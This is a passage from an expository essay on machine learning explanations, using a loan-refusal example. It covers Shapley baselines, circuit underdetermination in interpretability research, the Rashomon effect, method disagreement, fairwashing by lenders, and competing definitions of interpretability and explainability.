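A baseline is not strictly a contrast class, because it consists of applicants, not outcomes. If the baseline is a single approved applicant, the question is closer to what Gijsbers calls a contrast of parallels. The baseline applicant may also have the same result as Ana. Suppose we choose someone with a high income, low savings and high debt, whom the lender would refuse too. The Shapley values are then −1/2 for income, 0 for savings and +1/2 for debt. On van Fraassen's theory, we cannot ask why the lender refused Ana rather than this applicant, since it refuses them both. The program still returns scores,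 and someone who sees only the −1/2 for income could easily conclude that Ana did worse because of her income. Users of the method should therefore check whether the lender would approve the baseline applicant.

### Each answer gives part of the causes

Even a clear question can have many correct answers. In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis describes a car crash caused jointly by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. If any one of these had been absent, the crash would not have happened or would have been much less likely. Each also has its own causes, such as the upbringing that made the driver reckless.

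Suppose one person says the cause of the crash was the bald tyre, another says it was the driver's drunkenness, and a third says it was his upbringing. Lewis thinks they may agree about the crash's whole causal history and disagree only about which part of it is most salient, meaning most worth mentioning for the purpose at hand. One may be looking for something people can fix, and another for somebody to blame.

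Lewis holds that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. The simplest way is to name a cause, but we can also say what the history does not include, as when someone explains that a spy's presence at a sudden death was just a coincidence. Lewis calls the whole truth about an event's causal history its whole explanation, and thinks it very unlikely that anyone could ever know or convey all of it. If he is right, every explanation people give is partial, so one event can have many explanations.

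The two counterfactual answers to Ana fit this account well. The refusal depended on both her income and her savings, and each answer identifies one of them. Earlier causes might include her employer's decision not to raise her pay, a repair bill that used up her savings, and a manager's decision to adopt the lending rule. An officer who mentions one of these causes has no reason to deny the others.

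A listener may mistake a partial answer for the whole one. If the officer mentions only income, Ana may conclude that saving more would not help. The officer can prevent this by saying that either change would have been enough.

### Answers at different levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Yao adapts these levels to AI models and adds the social setting in which people use a model.

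We can explain Ana's refusal at each level, and all these explanations can be true at once. The lender's system approves people who meet two of three conditions, and she meets one. Its program might add up the conditions an applicant meets and compare the total with two. The computer stores the total as a pattern of electrical charges. In the wider setting, the lender lets the program decide, whereas another lender might have asked an employee to review the case.

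According to Yao, we still need the higher levels even when we have the lower ones. Describing how electrons move through a processor would not improve an explanation of what a program does, even though the computer runs the program by moving them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about biology. One person studying a brain circuit can treat the firing of a neuron as a simple step, while another explains the firing by the opening and closing of channels in the cell, and neither account is the only true mechanism.

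But explanations at different levels have to be consistent with each other. If a description of the program shows that it never reads an applicant's savings, the lender cannot be applying the two-out-of-three rule, even if its managers believe it is.

### Rivals that fit the same evidence

Two answers at the same level can conflict. The lender's program either counts conditions or looks up each applicant in a stored list, and someone who sees only its decisions cannot tell which. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence does not settle which explanation is correct.

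With an ordinary program, we can find out which explanation of its behavior is correct by reading the code. Researchers can also inspect and alter every part of a neural network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this access is enough to identify the correct explanation, using networks small enough to check a very large number of possible explanations.

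One of their networks had two layers of three neurons between its inputs and its output. They trained it to compute XOR, a function of two inputs that returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network can compute this in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is, and return 1 if either is true. Both methods give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

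Méloux and colleagues tried both of the main strategies in mechanistic interpretability:

- *Find the place, then the procedure.* They looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still computed XOR perfectly after they had removed everything else. They found 85. They then looked for logical steps that matched the activity of each circuit's neurons, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit.
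- *Choose the procedure, then find the place.* They took two candidate procedures and searched for groups of neurons that carried out the intermediate steps. To test a match, they set those neurons to the values they would have for another input and checked that the output changed as the procedure predicted. Both procedures passed perfectly, with 159 matches between them.

Altogether this gave more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons. As the two layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one interpretation by the first strategy, and under 2 per cent had exactly one match by the second. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four functions.

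Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody can check every circuit in a large network, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in this one's last few layers alone.

These counts probably overstate the number of true rivals. All 85 circuits can be such that each would compute XOR by itself. They conflict only if we claim that each one is how the intact network gets its answer. But even two procedures with different intermediate steps are enough to show that passing a test researchers rely on to find the right procedure doesn't establish that the network uses it, since both passed.

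### Do larger models have the same problem?

In a partial reply, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuits can look different without working differently. They studied how five language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, copy sequences. After a sequence such as A B C D and later A B C, the model should continue with D. They extracted 75 circuits, using common words for some and rare words for others.

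The circuits differed in structure, and those for rare words were larger. But connections that appeared only in the circuits for one group of words also helped with other groups. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the groups achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits. The tests did find a difference in small models that they knew used different components for two rules.

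If that is right, many explanations seem different only because they describe the model at the wrong level, much as two copies of a program seem different if we describe them by where they are stored in a computer's memory. This addresses the worry about where a computation takes place better than the worry about which computation it is. Méloux and colleagues found different procedures as well as different locations, and a copying task gives models fewer ways to differ.

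The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach their decisions. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts who used the same tool with different but defensible settings would document the same thing. He tested 15,840 combinations of settings on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, using a task in which the model has to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. 7,561 combinations produced a circuit, and he turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were responsible and how many components took part.

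The statements differed in 73.2 per cent of pairs. The most common statement (41.1 per cent) placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5 per cent) placed it in the late layers. Some of the differences were only in circuit size. But when Mahale compared circuits of the same size by location alone, 27.1 per cent of pairs still differed.

Mahale also denies that his circuits are interchangeable. After correcting for chance, he found that the examples one circuit answered correctly were almost no help in predicting which ones another would. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the smallest circuits were right only about half the time. A circuit that does no better than guessing hardly explains the model's success, so a disagreement between two such circuits is not a disagreement between two good explanations. The result does show that the tool will produce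 a statement for an official document from a very poor circuit. The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale makes no claim about larger models.

A third result suggests that some of the alternatives are compatible. When Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed 18 neurons from a language model, the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested how many neurons in such a group are necessary. He used three smaller models and 20 questions that take two steps to answer, such as finding a film's hero and then that hero's enemy. For each question a model could answer reliably, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activity with what it had been when the model answered only the first step. He then repeated this for all 4,096 subsets of the 12.

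For the *Lion King* question, between four and eight neurons were enough to change the answer, depending on the model. For many questions, two groups with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. This was true for 3 of the 10 questions on which all twelve neurons together changed the answer in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third. It was more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower, although Yavuz calls that finding exploratory.

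Ana's case has the same structure, and the two claims are also compatible there. Neither group of neurons is the only explanation of the answer.

### Several models that fit equally well

Many other models may fit the training data as well as the one being explained. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same incident.

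Suppose the lender found its rule by training a model on past loans, and none of the borrowers had a low income, high savings and low debt. The records would then fit another rule equally well, which approves anyone with a high income who also meets at least one of the other conditions. The two rules disagree only about the kind of applicant missing from the records. Both refuse Ana, but for different reasons:

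| | Any two conditions | High income and one other |
|---|---|---|
| Would a high income alone have been enough for Ana? | Yes | Yes |
| Would high savings alone have been enough? | Yes | No |
| Shapley values for income, savings and debt, compared with an applicant who meets all three conditions | −1/2, −1/2, 0 | −1, 0, 0 |

Each column correctly describes its own rule, so there is no disagreement about either model. But whether Ana should save depends on which rule the training happened to produce, and the lender's records give no reason to prefer one rule over the other. If we want to learn about borrowers rather than the lender, the two rules conflict, because they imply different things about how people with low incomes, high savings and low debt repay. The lender would have to lend to some of these people to find out which rule is right about them.

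*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) measured this effect on 20 datasets by comparing feature attributions for pairs of models that made the same prediction. In 76.8 per cent of the pairs, the models differed on at least one of the three most important features. This condition is fairly easy to meet, and only 8.0 per cent of pairs had none of the three in common. A linear model and one built from decision trees disagreed more often, in 87.6 per cent of pairs.

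In one of the datasets, which contained census data, the differences sometimes involved a person's sex. If sex is among the top three features for the linear model but not for the tree model, only an auditor who examines the linear model will suspect discrimination, even though both models made the same prediction.

### When methods disagree about one model

Different explanation methods often give different results for the same model and case. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in their 2022 paper *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Sarpong and Commey report that the study that formalised the problem compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people often treat as interchangeable. A rank correlation is 1 if two methods put the features in the same order and about 0 if their orders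 are unrelated.

Ana's case shows how this can happen without any mistake. We fitted a linear formula to all eight possible applicants, weighted equally, and found that income, savings and debt had effects of the same size, 0.50. With the same eight applicants as the baseline, debt's Shapley value is only half the size of income's. The linear formula describes how much each condition matters on average across all applicants, while the Shapley values divide the difference between Ana's result and the average result among the conditions. Someone who reads both outputs as "the importance of debt" will wrongly conclude that they contradict each other.

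Sarpong and Commey therefore argue that much of the reported disagreement should be expected. Two methods may calculate different quantities because they use different baselines or handle missing features differently. They advise checking first that both methods explain the same output of the model and use the same features, and then comparing the other choices. Only instability, where one method gives different orders on repeated runs with identical settings, counts against the method itself.

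*GRANITE* (2026) defines disagreement more narrowly. Two explanations disagree only if they concern the same behaviour and measure the same kind of influence, but differ in how they remove features or how they treat effects that features have in combination. The paper then presents a way to find regions of the data where such explanations agree. Within those regions, a user does not have to decide which approach is correct.

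Choices within a single method can also change the explanation. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) examines a model that detects floods in radar images. The paper uses methods that cover part of an image and record how the model's prediction changes. The resulting attributions depend on the baseline, which is what replaces the covered part. The paper cites a recommendation that researchers choose a baseline to suit what they want to explain.

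### Accepting several explanations

Explanatory pluralism is the view that we often need several different explanations of the same thing. Yao distinguishes four types of explanation that people want from AI: those that reveal a model's inner mechanisms, those that make an output understandable, those that help people predict what the model will do, and those that justify using it in a particular setting. He thinks each type should have its own standard of success, based on what it enables people to change. An engineer's excellent account of a faulty component can still be useless to Ana.

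Williams and colleagues apply pluralism to mechanistic interpretability. They say there may be no single correct way to divide a network into parts, and suggest judging each division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Researchers often assume that there is one correct division, so when sparse autoencoders yield more or fewer features depending on the experimenter's settings, many see this as a failure to find the true features.

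Pluralism is plausible when one division is finer than another, as a street map is finer than a map of the country, but it does not help when two accounts contradict each other. The same behaviour cannot depend mainly on the early layers and also mainly on the late ones. Méloux and colleagues anticipated the pluralist reply and looked for explanations with the same goal and the same way of simplifying the network, so that a difference in purpose could not account for the conflict.

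### Choosing by purpose

If several answers are true, the best one to give can depend on why the person is asking. If Ana wants a loan next month, and her family can give her some money but her employer will not raise her pay, she needs to hear about savings. A regulator who wants to know how the lender treats people with low incomes should compare her with an applicant who differs from her only in income. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* adds that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has, and that someone who wants to guarantee a model's performance may need more detail than someone who wants to make rough adjustments to the model.

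Some researchers go further and say that usefulness is enough. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues warned that an experiment inside a network can activate a normally dormant pathway and so give a false picture of how the network works. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation still let people predict and control the model. That is a good defence if the goal is control, but the explanation does not show how the model normally produces its output, because a dormant pathway plays no part in that process.

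Purpose can therefore help us choose among correct explanations, but it cannot make an explanation correct. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) draws a related distinction between properties that scientists happen to value in explanations and "explanatory virtues", which reliably indicate truth. Simplicity is an obvious candidate for such a virtue, but Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler circuits did not single out one explanation. They also doubt that we should reject a completely different account just because it needs one more neuron.

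### Reporting the whole set

Another response is to give all the explanations instead of choosing one. The officer can easily do this for Ana by mentioning both income and savings. Separate runs of a counterfactual search may differ in which of the two they change, but every run supports the combined statement.

Mahale proposes a formal version for official documents. An analyst would first list all the defensible settings and publish fixed instructions for turning each result into a statement. After running every combination, the analyst would calculate the share that gives the most common statement, written π*. The statement is fit to file if

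π* ≥ 1 − α

where α is the amount of disagreement a regulator will tolerate. With a tolerance of 20 per cent, four-fifths of the results would have to agree. In Mahale's experiment the share was 41.1 per cent, so the statement fails. Making it vaguer helped but not enough. The vaguest statement he tested had only two possible versions, and the more common one had a share of 72.9 per cent.

This spares a regulator from deciding which settings are correct. But most of the settings could share the same error, so they could agree and still be wrong. The result also depends on who draws up the list. Mahale used only settings available in one software library, and notes that the library lacked at least one defensible option.

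### Treating disagreement as a fault

Mahale thinks an audit is worth having only if two auditors would reach the same conclusion. On this view, disagreement between explanations of one system is a defect in the evidence. That standard is reasonable for someone who has to certify a system, but too strict as a general rule, because two auditors who investigate different questions about Ana's refusal should get different answers.

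If explanations still conflict once the question is fixed, the remedy is a stricter test. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a mechanistic explanation should account for all the states of the network and give causal reasons for leaving any component out. They also describe a proposal to test an explanation against several independent standards. They do not claim that either approach would leave exactly one explanation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics make identical predictions but describe the world differently, and the same may be true of different explanations of a network.

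Stricter tests can at least eliminate some candidate explanations. In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons that seemed to help a model name capital cities. Setting their activity to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for new questions. But when he replaced the neurons' values with those they had for other capitals, almost nothing changed. So although the neurons had passed the usual checks, he found no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

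### Choosing the convenient answer

Whoever produces the explanation usually also chooses the baseline, the method and the settings. Suppose a newspaper accuses the lender of turning away people with low incomes. The lender could compare Ana with the applicant with a low income, high savings and low debt, and publish scores of 0 for income, −1 for savings and 0 for debt. Every score is correct, but income was bound to score 0 because the lender picked the one approved applicant whose income is as low as Ana's.

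Mattioli and colleagues call this risk "fairwashing", in which a simplified explanation makes an unfair model look fair. The Rashomon effect creates another opportunity for fairwashing. A lender might have two equally accurate models, only one of which ranks sex among its most important features. It could deploy the other and show that model's explanations to an auditor. This may be an improvement if the deployed model relies less on sex, but a low ranking does not establish that, because the model may rely on other features closely related to sex.

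Mahale compares the problem to one in psychology, where researchers who can choose how to analyse their data after seeing it can make almost any result look significant. Psychologists responded in part by publishing their plans in advance, and Mahale did the same for his own experiment. A lender could likewise commit to a baseline before it knows who will apply. This would stop it from choosing a new baseline for each complaint, though it could still choose one that suits it in most cases.

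Letting the applicant choose the comparison would be a stronger safeguard. If Ana can ask how she compares with someone who has a high income but is otherwise like her, the lender has to report a score of −1 for income. But she would have to know that the scores depend on a baseline to think of asking.

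## Explainable and interpretable: the competing definitions

Suppose a regulator requires lenders to use "explainable" models but doesn't define the word. A lender whose neural network nobody can follow could add a program that prints a reason for each refusal, then choose a definition of "explainable" that lets it claim to comply. Researchers would disagree about whether the claim was true, because they define the word in incompatible ways.

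### Definitions that conflict

Some researchers see no difference between "explainable" and "interpretable". *A Survey of Explainable AI Terminology* (Clinciu and Hastie, 2019) quotes Miller as writing "I equate interpretability with explainability".

Gilpin and colleagues treat explainability as more demanding than interpretability: "Explainable models are interpretable by default, but the reverse is not always true." On their account, a system is interpretable if it produces descriptions simple enough for a person to understand. To be explainable, it must also describe its operation completely enough for people to question and audit it. A more complete description lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations, but it is usually harder to understand. They therefore suggest judging a method over the range from its simplest description to its most complete.

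Rudin uses "interpretable" and "explainable" for two rival approaches. In an interpretable model, people have restricted the model's form to make it useful to someone or consistent with what they know about the subject. For example, a lender might require that a higher income never counts against an applicant. She says no single definition can cover every field, though models with few terms often qualify because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. "Explainable" machine learning, by contrast, leaves the black box as it is and builds a second model to explain it.

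In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) write that "interpretation is something that one does to an explanation to make it more understandable." Suppose a network has learned to return the absolute value of a number, so that both −3 and 3 give 3. The function y = |x| explains all its outputs. Someone who cares only about positive inputs can replace it with the simpler y = x, which gives the same outputs for those inputs. Erasmus and colleagues call this a local interpretation, because the new function explains only some of the outputs that the old one did. An interpretation can also be approximate, as when a simple formula g replaces a network f and the squared difference (f(x) − g(x))² stays small. LIME's outputs are both local and approximate.

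Whether every explainable model is interpretable depends on how the terms are defined. Miller's usage implies that it is, because he treats the two words as synonyms, and Gilpin and colleagues make it true by definition. Rudin must disagree, because she uses "explainable machine learning" for work on models that are not interpretable. Erasmus and colleagues hold that a network is explainable however complex it is, but having an explanation doesn't guarantee that anyone can find one that is easier to understand.

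The lender's network would therefore fail Rudin's test for an interpretable model. Together with the program that prints reasons, it is a typical case of what she calls explainable machine learning. Gilpin and colleagues would ask whether the reasons help people predict other decisions and whether they would pass an audit. For Erasmus and colleagues, the network was already explainable before the lender attached the program.

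### Three newer proposals

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, object that people usually decide whether a model is explainable by intuition, which no regulator can audit. They say that a model is explainable if there is an explanation of it that is accurate, that its audience can understand, and that serves its purpose. They then offer a test:

1. Draw the model as a network of operations, with arrows showing where each result goes.
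2. Divide the drawing into parts, and state in plain words what each part does.
3. Give evidence for each statement, such as a mathematical derivation or an experiment that removes the part.
4. State how the parts combine, with evidence, until the statements cover the whole model.

The lending rule passes easily. One part counts the conditions an applicant meets, and another approves the applicant if the count is at least two. How the parts combine must be stated separately because knowing the parts may not be enough. If one part of a medical model calculates the risk from age and another calculates the risk from blood pressure, a doctor still has to know whether the model adds or multiplies the two risks.

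Feature attributions do not count as explanations under this test, because a list of scores is not a claim about what the model does, although it can be evidence for one. The type of model does not determine whether it is explainable. Merry and colleagues say that a large regression model may fail the test while a neural network with few connections passes. They apply the test to PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk that doctors use in New Zealand, and conclude that it is explainable.

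They also distinguish an explainable model from an explained one, for which somebody has done this work. Their test can show that a model is explainable, but not that it is unexplainable, because there may be an explanation that nobody has found yet. In practice, a company would have to explain its model to show that it was explainable. The test still depends on judgement, because the audience has to accept the evidence and find the statements understandable.

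Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define interpretability in terms of a model's structure and explainability in terms of its scientific content. Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable whether its constant is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ or 1, because its form stays the same. To explain a model, a physicist has to connect what it has learned with existing knowledge of the physical world. Gambhir and colleagues think a model can be interpretable without being explainable, but that the reverse is generally impossible, since one must identify something in the model before relating it to anything else.

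By this standard, the lending rule is interpretable, but it becomes explainable only when somebody connects it to knowledge of why borrowers repay. Under most of the other definitions, the rule would already be explainable, because they concern explanations of the model, not of the world. Gambhir and colleagues agree with Gilpin and colleagues that explainable models are interpretable, but they mean something quite different by that. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review from the same field, reverses the order, treating explanations as effective only if we can interpret them.

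Zhong defines the words by what people do, not as labels that sort AI systems into two groups. Interpreting is making sense of something, and explaining is giving an account meant to help someone else make sense of it. The bank officer interprets the lender's scores when she reads them, then explains the refusal to Ana, who has to interpret what the officer says. Interpretability is how far an observer can meaningfully understand a model or an account, and explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate such an account.

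This fits ordinary speech well, and it explains how a clear account can still leave Ana confused. But a regulator could not use it to approve a model without also saying who the observer is. Zhong adds that running software called an interpretation module does not mean anyone has interpreted anything.

Zhong also sorts earlier writers into three groups. The first treats interpretability as a prerequisite for explainability, the second, which includes Gilpin and colleagues, reverses this, and the third uses the words interchangeably. But Gilpin and colleagues also make interpretability necessary for explainability, so the first two groups disagree only if the first also holds that interpretability is sufficient. Zhong does describe the first group that way, as claiming that transparent models can explain their outputs by default.

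### What the words describe

Writers disagree partly because they apply the same adjective to different things. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) points out that an "interpretable machine learning technique" is often a technique for explaining a model that is not interpretable, so the adjective describes the method. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) defines explainability as "insights that lead to understanding", which depends on who receives them. It also reports that Montavon and colleagues use "interpretability" to mean translating an abstract concept, such as a predicted class, into terms a person can understand, and "explainability" to mean listing, in those terms, the factors that contributed to a particular decision.

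| What the word describes | "Interpretable" or "interpretability" | "Explainable" or "explainability" |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its form is restricted so that it is useful or respects existing knowledge (Rudin); people can understand or approximate its workings (Gambhir and colleagues) | It gives descriptions that are both understandable and complete (Gilpin and colleagues); an accurate, understandable and useful explanation of it exists (Merry and colleagues); people can connect it with scientific knowledge (Gambhir and colleagues) |
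| The method | It explains models that people cannot read, a usage that *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* criticises | It builds a second model to explain a black box (Rudin) |
| The output | It is simple enough to understand (Gilpin and colleagues); someone can turn it into a more understandable explanation (Erasmus and colleagues) | It lists the factors behind a decision in terms people understand (Montavon and colleagues) |
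| A relation between an output and a person | How far an observer can make sense of it (Zhong) | It gives someone insights that lead to understanding (*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*) |

Definitions in different rows are often compatible. The lending rule can be interpretable in Rudin's sense even if Ana cannot understand the letter that describes it. But the writers in the first row disagree with each other, because they would approve different models. The rows also overlap a little. Rudin applies "interpretable" to models, but a useful model has to be useful to a particular person.

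The name "mechanistic interpretability" fits badly with Rudin's vocabulary. Researchers in that field study large neural networks after training, and she calls such models uninterpretable. In her terms their work is post hoc explanation, although it examines the network's own components instead of fitting a surrogate. If the work ever succeeded completely, people could follow the network. The network could then become interpretable without any change to it, because Rudin says that a model with a completely faithful explanation would be interpretable.

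*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes a glossary to keep its usage consistent, but the glossary is itself inconsistent about mechanistic interpretability. An explanation attempt, as defined there, is meant to make decisions understandable to users, often with a second model, while an interpretation attempt is meant to find out how the model really works. The glossary then classes mechanistic interpretability as an explanation attempt, despite describing it as work on how a model's components produce its predictions.

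### What surveys of usage found

Clinciu and Hastie collected definitions of "transparency", "intelligibility", "interpretability" and "explainability". They selected publications by relevance and keyword, then chose by hand those that defined or compared the terms. They compared the quotations with dictionary entries and concluded that researchers often use the words interchangeably, which causes confusion. In their scheme, interpretability and explainability overlap only partly, because a system can be interpretable by its nature without providing an explanation.

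Dictionaries do not help much in distinguishing "explainable" from "interpretable". One of the entries Clinciu and Hastie quote gives "to explain" as a meaning of "interpret", so nobody can appeal to ordinary English to show that a rival has misused the words.

Their survey has no counts, and they chose the papers by hand, so it shows that the definitions vary but not how common each one is. Zhong's review has the same limitation. He chose works for their conceptual variety and says they cannot support claims about prevalence.

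Later surveys suggest that noticing the difference between the terms has not much changed how people use them. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) says that interpretable AI usually means designing understandable models and explainable AI means techniques for making results understandable. It adds that some studies treat interpretable AI as a subfield of explainable AI, but it does not distinguish the two itself.

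### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin's distinction matters to her because she thinks one of the two approaches is dangerous. Her argument that people should not rely on post hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions has five parts:

1. **Accuracy.** Choosing a readable model need not cost accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms tested on fixed data differed by at most 1 per cent. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, and this improved the predictions significantly.
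2. **Faithfulness.** An explanation that agrees with a model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases. Even one that reproduces nearly all the predictions may rely on different features.
3. **Detail.** A correct explanation may leave out too much. Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look almost the same. They show where the network looked but not what it did with what was there.
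4. **Outside information.** A judge may know things that a model does not use. COMPAS, the tool that predicts new arrests, ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not realise this.
5. **Human error.** COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If people mistype 1 per cent of them, independently of one another, about 73 per cent of questionnaires will contain an error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73).

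She illustrates the problem of faithfulness with ProPublica, a news organisation that accused COMPAS of racial bias. ProPublica fitted a linear formula to the tool's scores and found that the formula depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a formula that uses race can imitate a model that does not. COMPAS may depend on race only through these correlations, and ProPublica could not rule this out with its formula.

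This is a strong objection to treating a surrogate's features as the model's own. It has less force against a counterfactual search, which runs the original model instead of imitating it. Rudin objects to counterfactuals for a different reason. A letter may correctly say that an applicant would have got a loan with $1,000 less debt, but it is less useful because the smallest change for one person may not be the smallest for another, and the lender's data may not show which change is easiest.

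Rudin's examples of outside information and human error both come from COMPAS, which does not suit her argument very well. She says that COMPAS is not a machine learning model and that, judging by its documentation, people could read it if the company did not keep it secret. Publishing COMPAS would let judges see that it ignores the seriousness of the crime. It would not reduce the typing errors, because a readable formula with 130 inputs would have just as many, so those errors are a reason to use fewer inputs.

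Her claim about accuracy is weaker for images. She concedes that in computer vision, deep learning predicts much better than other methods and interpretability is harder to define. But she says researchers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. She also concedes that readable models can take more expertise and computation to build, but thinks the extra work is justified when a mistake could keep someone in prison.

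Part of the dispute is about terminology. Rudin proposes that researchers call approximations to a black box "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of "explanations". The new names would be less misleading, but the proposal also implies that these approximations can contain useful information. Afroogh and colleagues' definition of explainable AI is less helpful. It requires the second model, which explains the black box, to be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, because a black box with a completely faithful explanation would count as interpretable. Under this definition, no experiment could show that an explanation of a black box is faithful, however good the methods became.

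Rudin makes two policy proposals. One would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The other would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a stricter version of the first proposal, which would ban black boxes unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. It predicts that very few black boxes would be allowed. Such a proof would usually be impossible, since nobody can try every interpretable model. The reporting requirement is easier to defend because it would produce the evidence needed to check Rudin's claim about accuracy, and people could support it whether or not they believe that claim.

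### Are the words worth defining?

Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, doubts that interpretability is a single idea, and Erasmus and colleagues quote him as saying that it "reflects several distinct concepts". He argues that neither new algorithms nor new experiments will solve a problem that researchers have not clearly defined. Two teams could each improve "interpretability" by their own measure while pursuing different goals, since one might be making models easier to step through while the other makes people trust them more.

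The philosopher Krishnan goes further in *Against Interpretability*. Erasmus and colleagues report her as arguing that searching for definitions is a mistake, because it encourages people to think that the only way to deal with an opaque network is to make it more transparent. There may be other ways to get what they want.

The lender's case makes this plausible. A regulator who suspects discrimination can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the results. A manager who wants to know whether the model predicts repayment can check it against later loans. Neither needs to understand the network's internal workings or define "interpretable".

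One of Rudin's own examples supports Krishnan to some extent. During the 2018 California wildfires, the output of a private company's model indicated good air quality, while other models indicated danger and people found ash on their cars. People could tell that something was wrong without inspecting the model. But Rudin says outsiders will never find out why it failed, because the company keeps the model secret. Testing can show that a model is unreliable without showing how to repair it.

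A definition that suits one purpose may not suit another. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a survey by Bhatt and colleagues (2020), which found that organisations often use explanations only internally, to fix problems, and don't show them to the people affected.

Erasmus and colleagues accept that there are other solutions but deny that this makes definitions pointless. They are right at least where a rule uses the word, because if a law requires lenders to use an explainable model, a court has to decide what that means, and lenders need to know beforehand. Researchers can often more simply state their purpose directly. "People can predict the model's output" is a clearer goal than "the model is interpretable", and researchers can test it with an experiment.

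### Do people use simple models better?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) argue in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that nobody can measure interpretability directly. They instead changed features of a model that are supposed to make it interpretable, such as its size, and measured effects that are supposed to follow, such as whether people notice its mistakes. If "interpretable" names one property, these effects should appear together.

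The researchers recruited 3,800 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small tasks, and registered their hypotheses before each of four experiments. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some saw the numbers by which the model multiplied each feature ("clear"), and others saw only its inputs and prediction ("black box"). Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

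The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of the four groups and in a fifth group without a model. After ten practice apartments, they saw twelve more. For each one, participants with a model guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The gap between their guess and the prediction measured how well they could simulate the model, and the gap between their own estimate and the prediction measured how closely they followed it.

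The last two apartments tested whether participants would notice a bad prediction. Both models added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms. One of the apartments, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so its two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price. One might expect participants who understood the model to notice this and give a lower estimate.

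People who saw the clear two-feature model were much better at guessing its predictions than the other groups. But they did not follow it significantly more closely than others followed the eight-feature black box, even though following either model on ordinary apartments would have made their estimates more accurate. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw a clear model stayed closer to its mistaken prediction than those who saw a black box.

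Three more experiments checked these results. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the presentation had no effect.

| Participants | What was new | Did people follow the clear two-feature model more closely than the eight-feature black box? | Were people with a clear model worse at correcting the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | First experiment | No (p = 0.50) | Yes (p = 0.003) |
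| 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical American ones | No (p = 0.63) | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No (p = 0.38) | No (p = 0.85) |
| 800 | Some people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Not tested | Yes without the warning (p < 0.001); no significant difference with it |

In the third experiment, the researchers also measured how far people moved their guesses towards the model's prediction. Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway and scores 0.5. These scores did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box either.

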